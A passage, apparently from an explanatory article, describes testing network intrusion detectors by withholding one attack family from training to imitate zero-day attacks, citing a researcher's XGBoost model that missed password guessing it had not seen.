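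Another advantage of withholding a family is that it takes "a few extra training runs", as Zaro puts it, and no new data. Anyone with a copy of a public dataset can repeat the test and compare results, which is difficult with stored traffic from a private company. If researchers had to wait for recordings of real zero-day attacks, most detectors would never be tested on unseen attacks.

The test also finds serious failures that tests on known attacks hide. Zaro's XGBoost model, for example, missed nearly all password guessing unless it had trained on some. That result is useful whether or not withheld password guessing counts as a zero-day attack, because an operator can add a simple rule that counts failed logins before an attacker exposes the gap.
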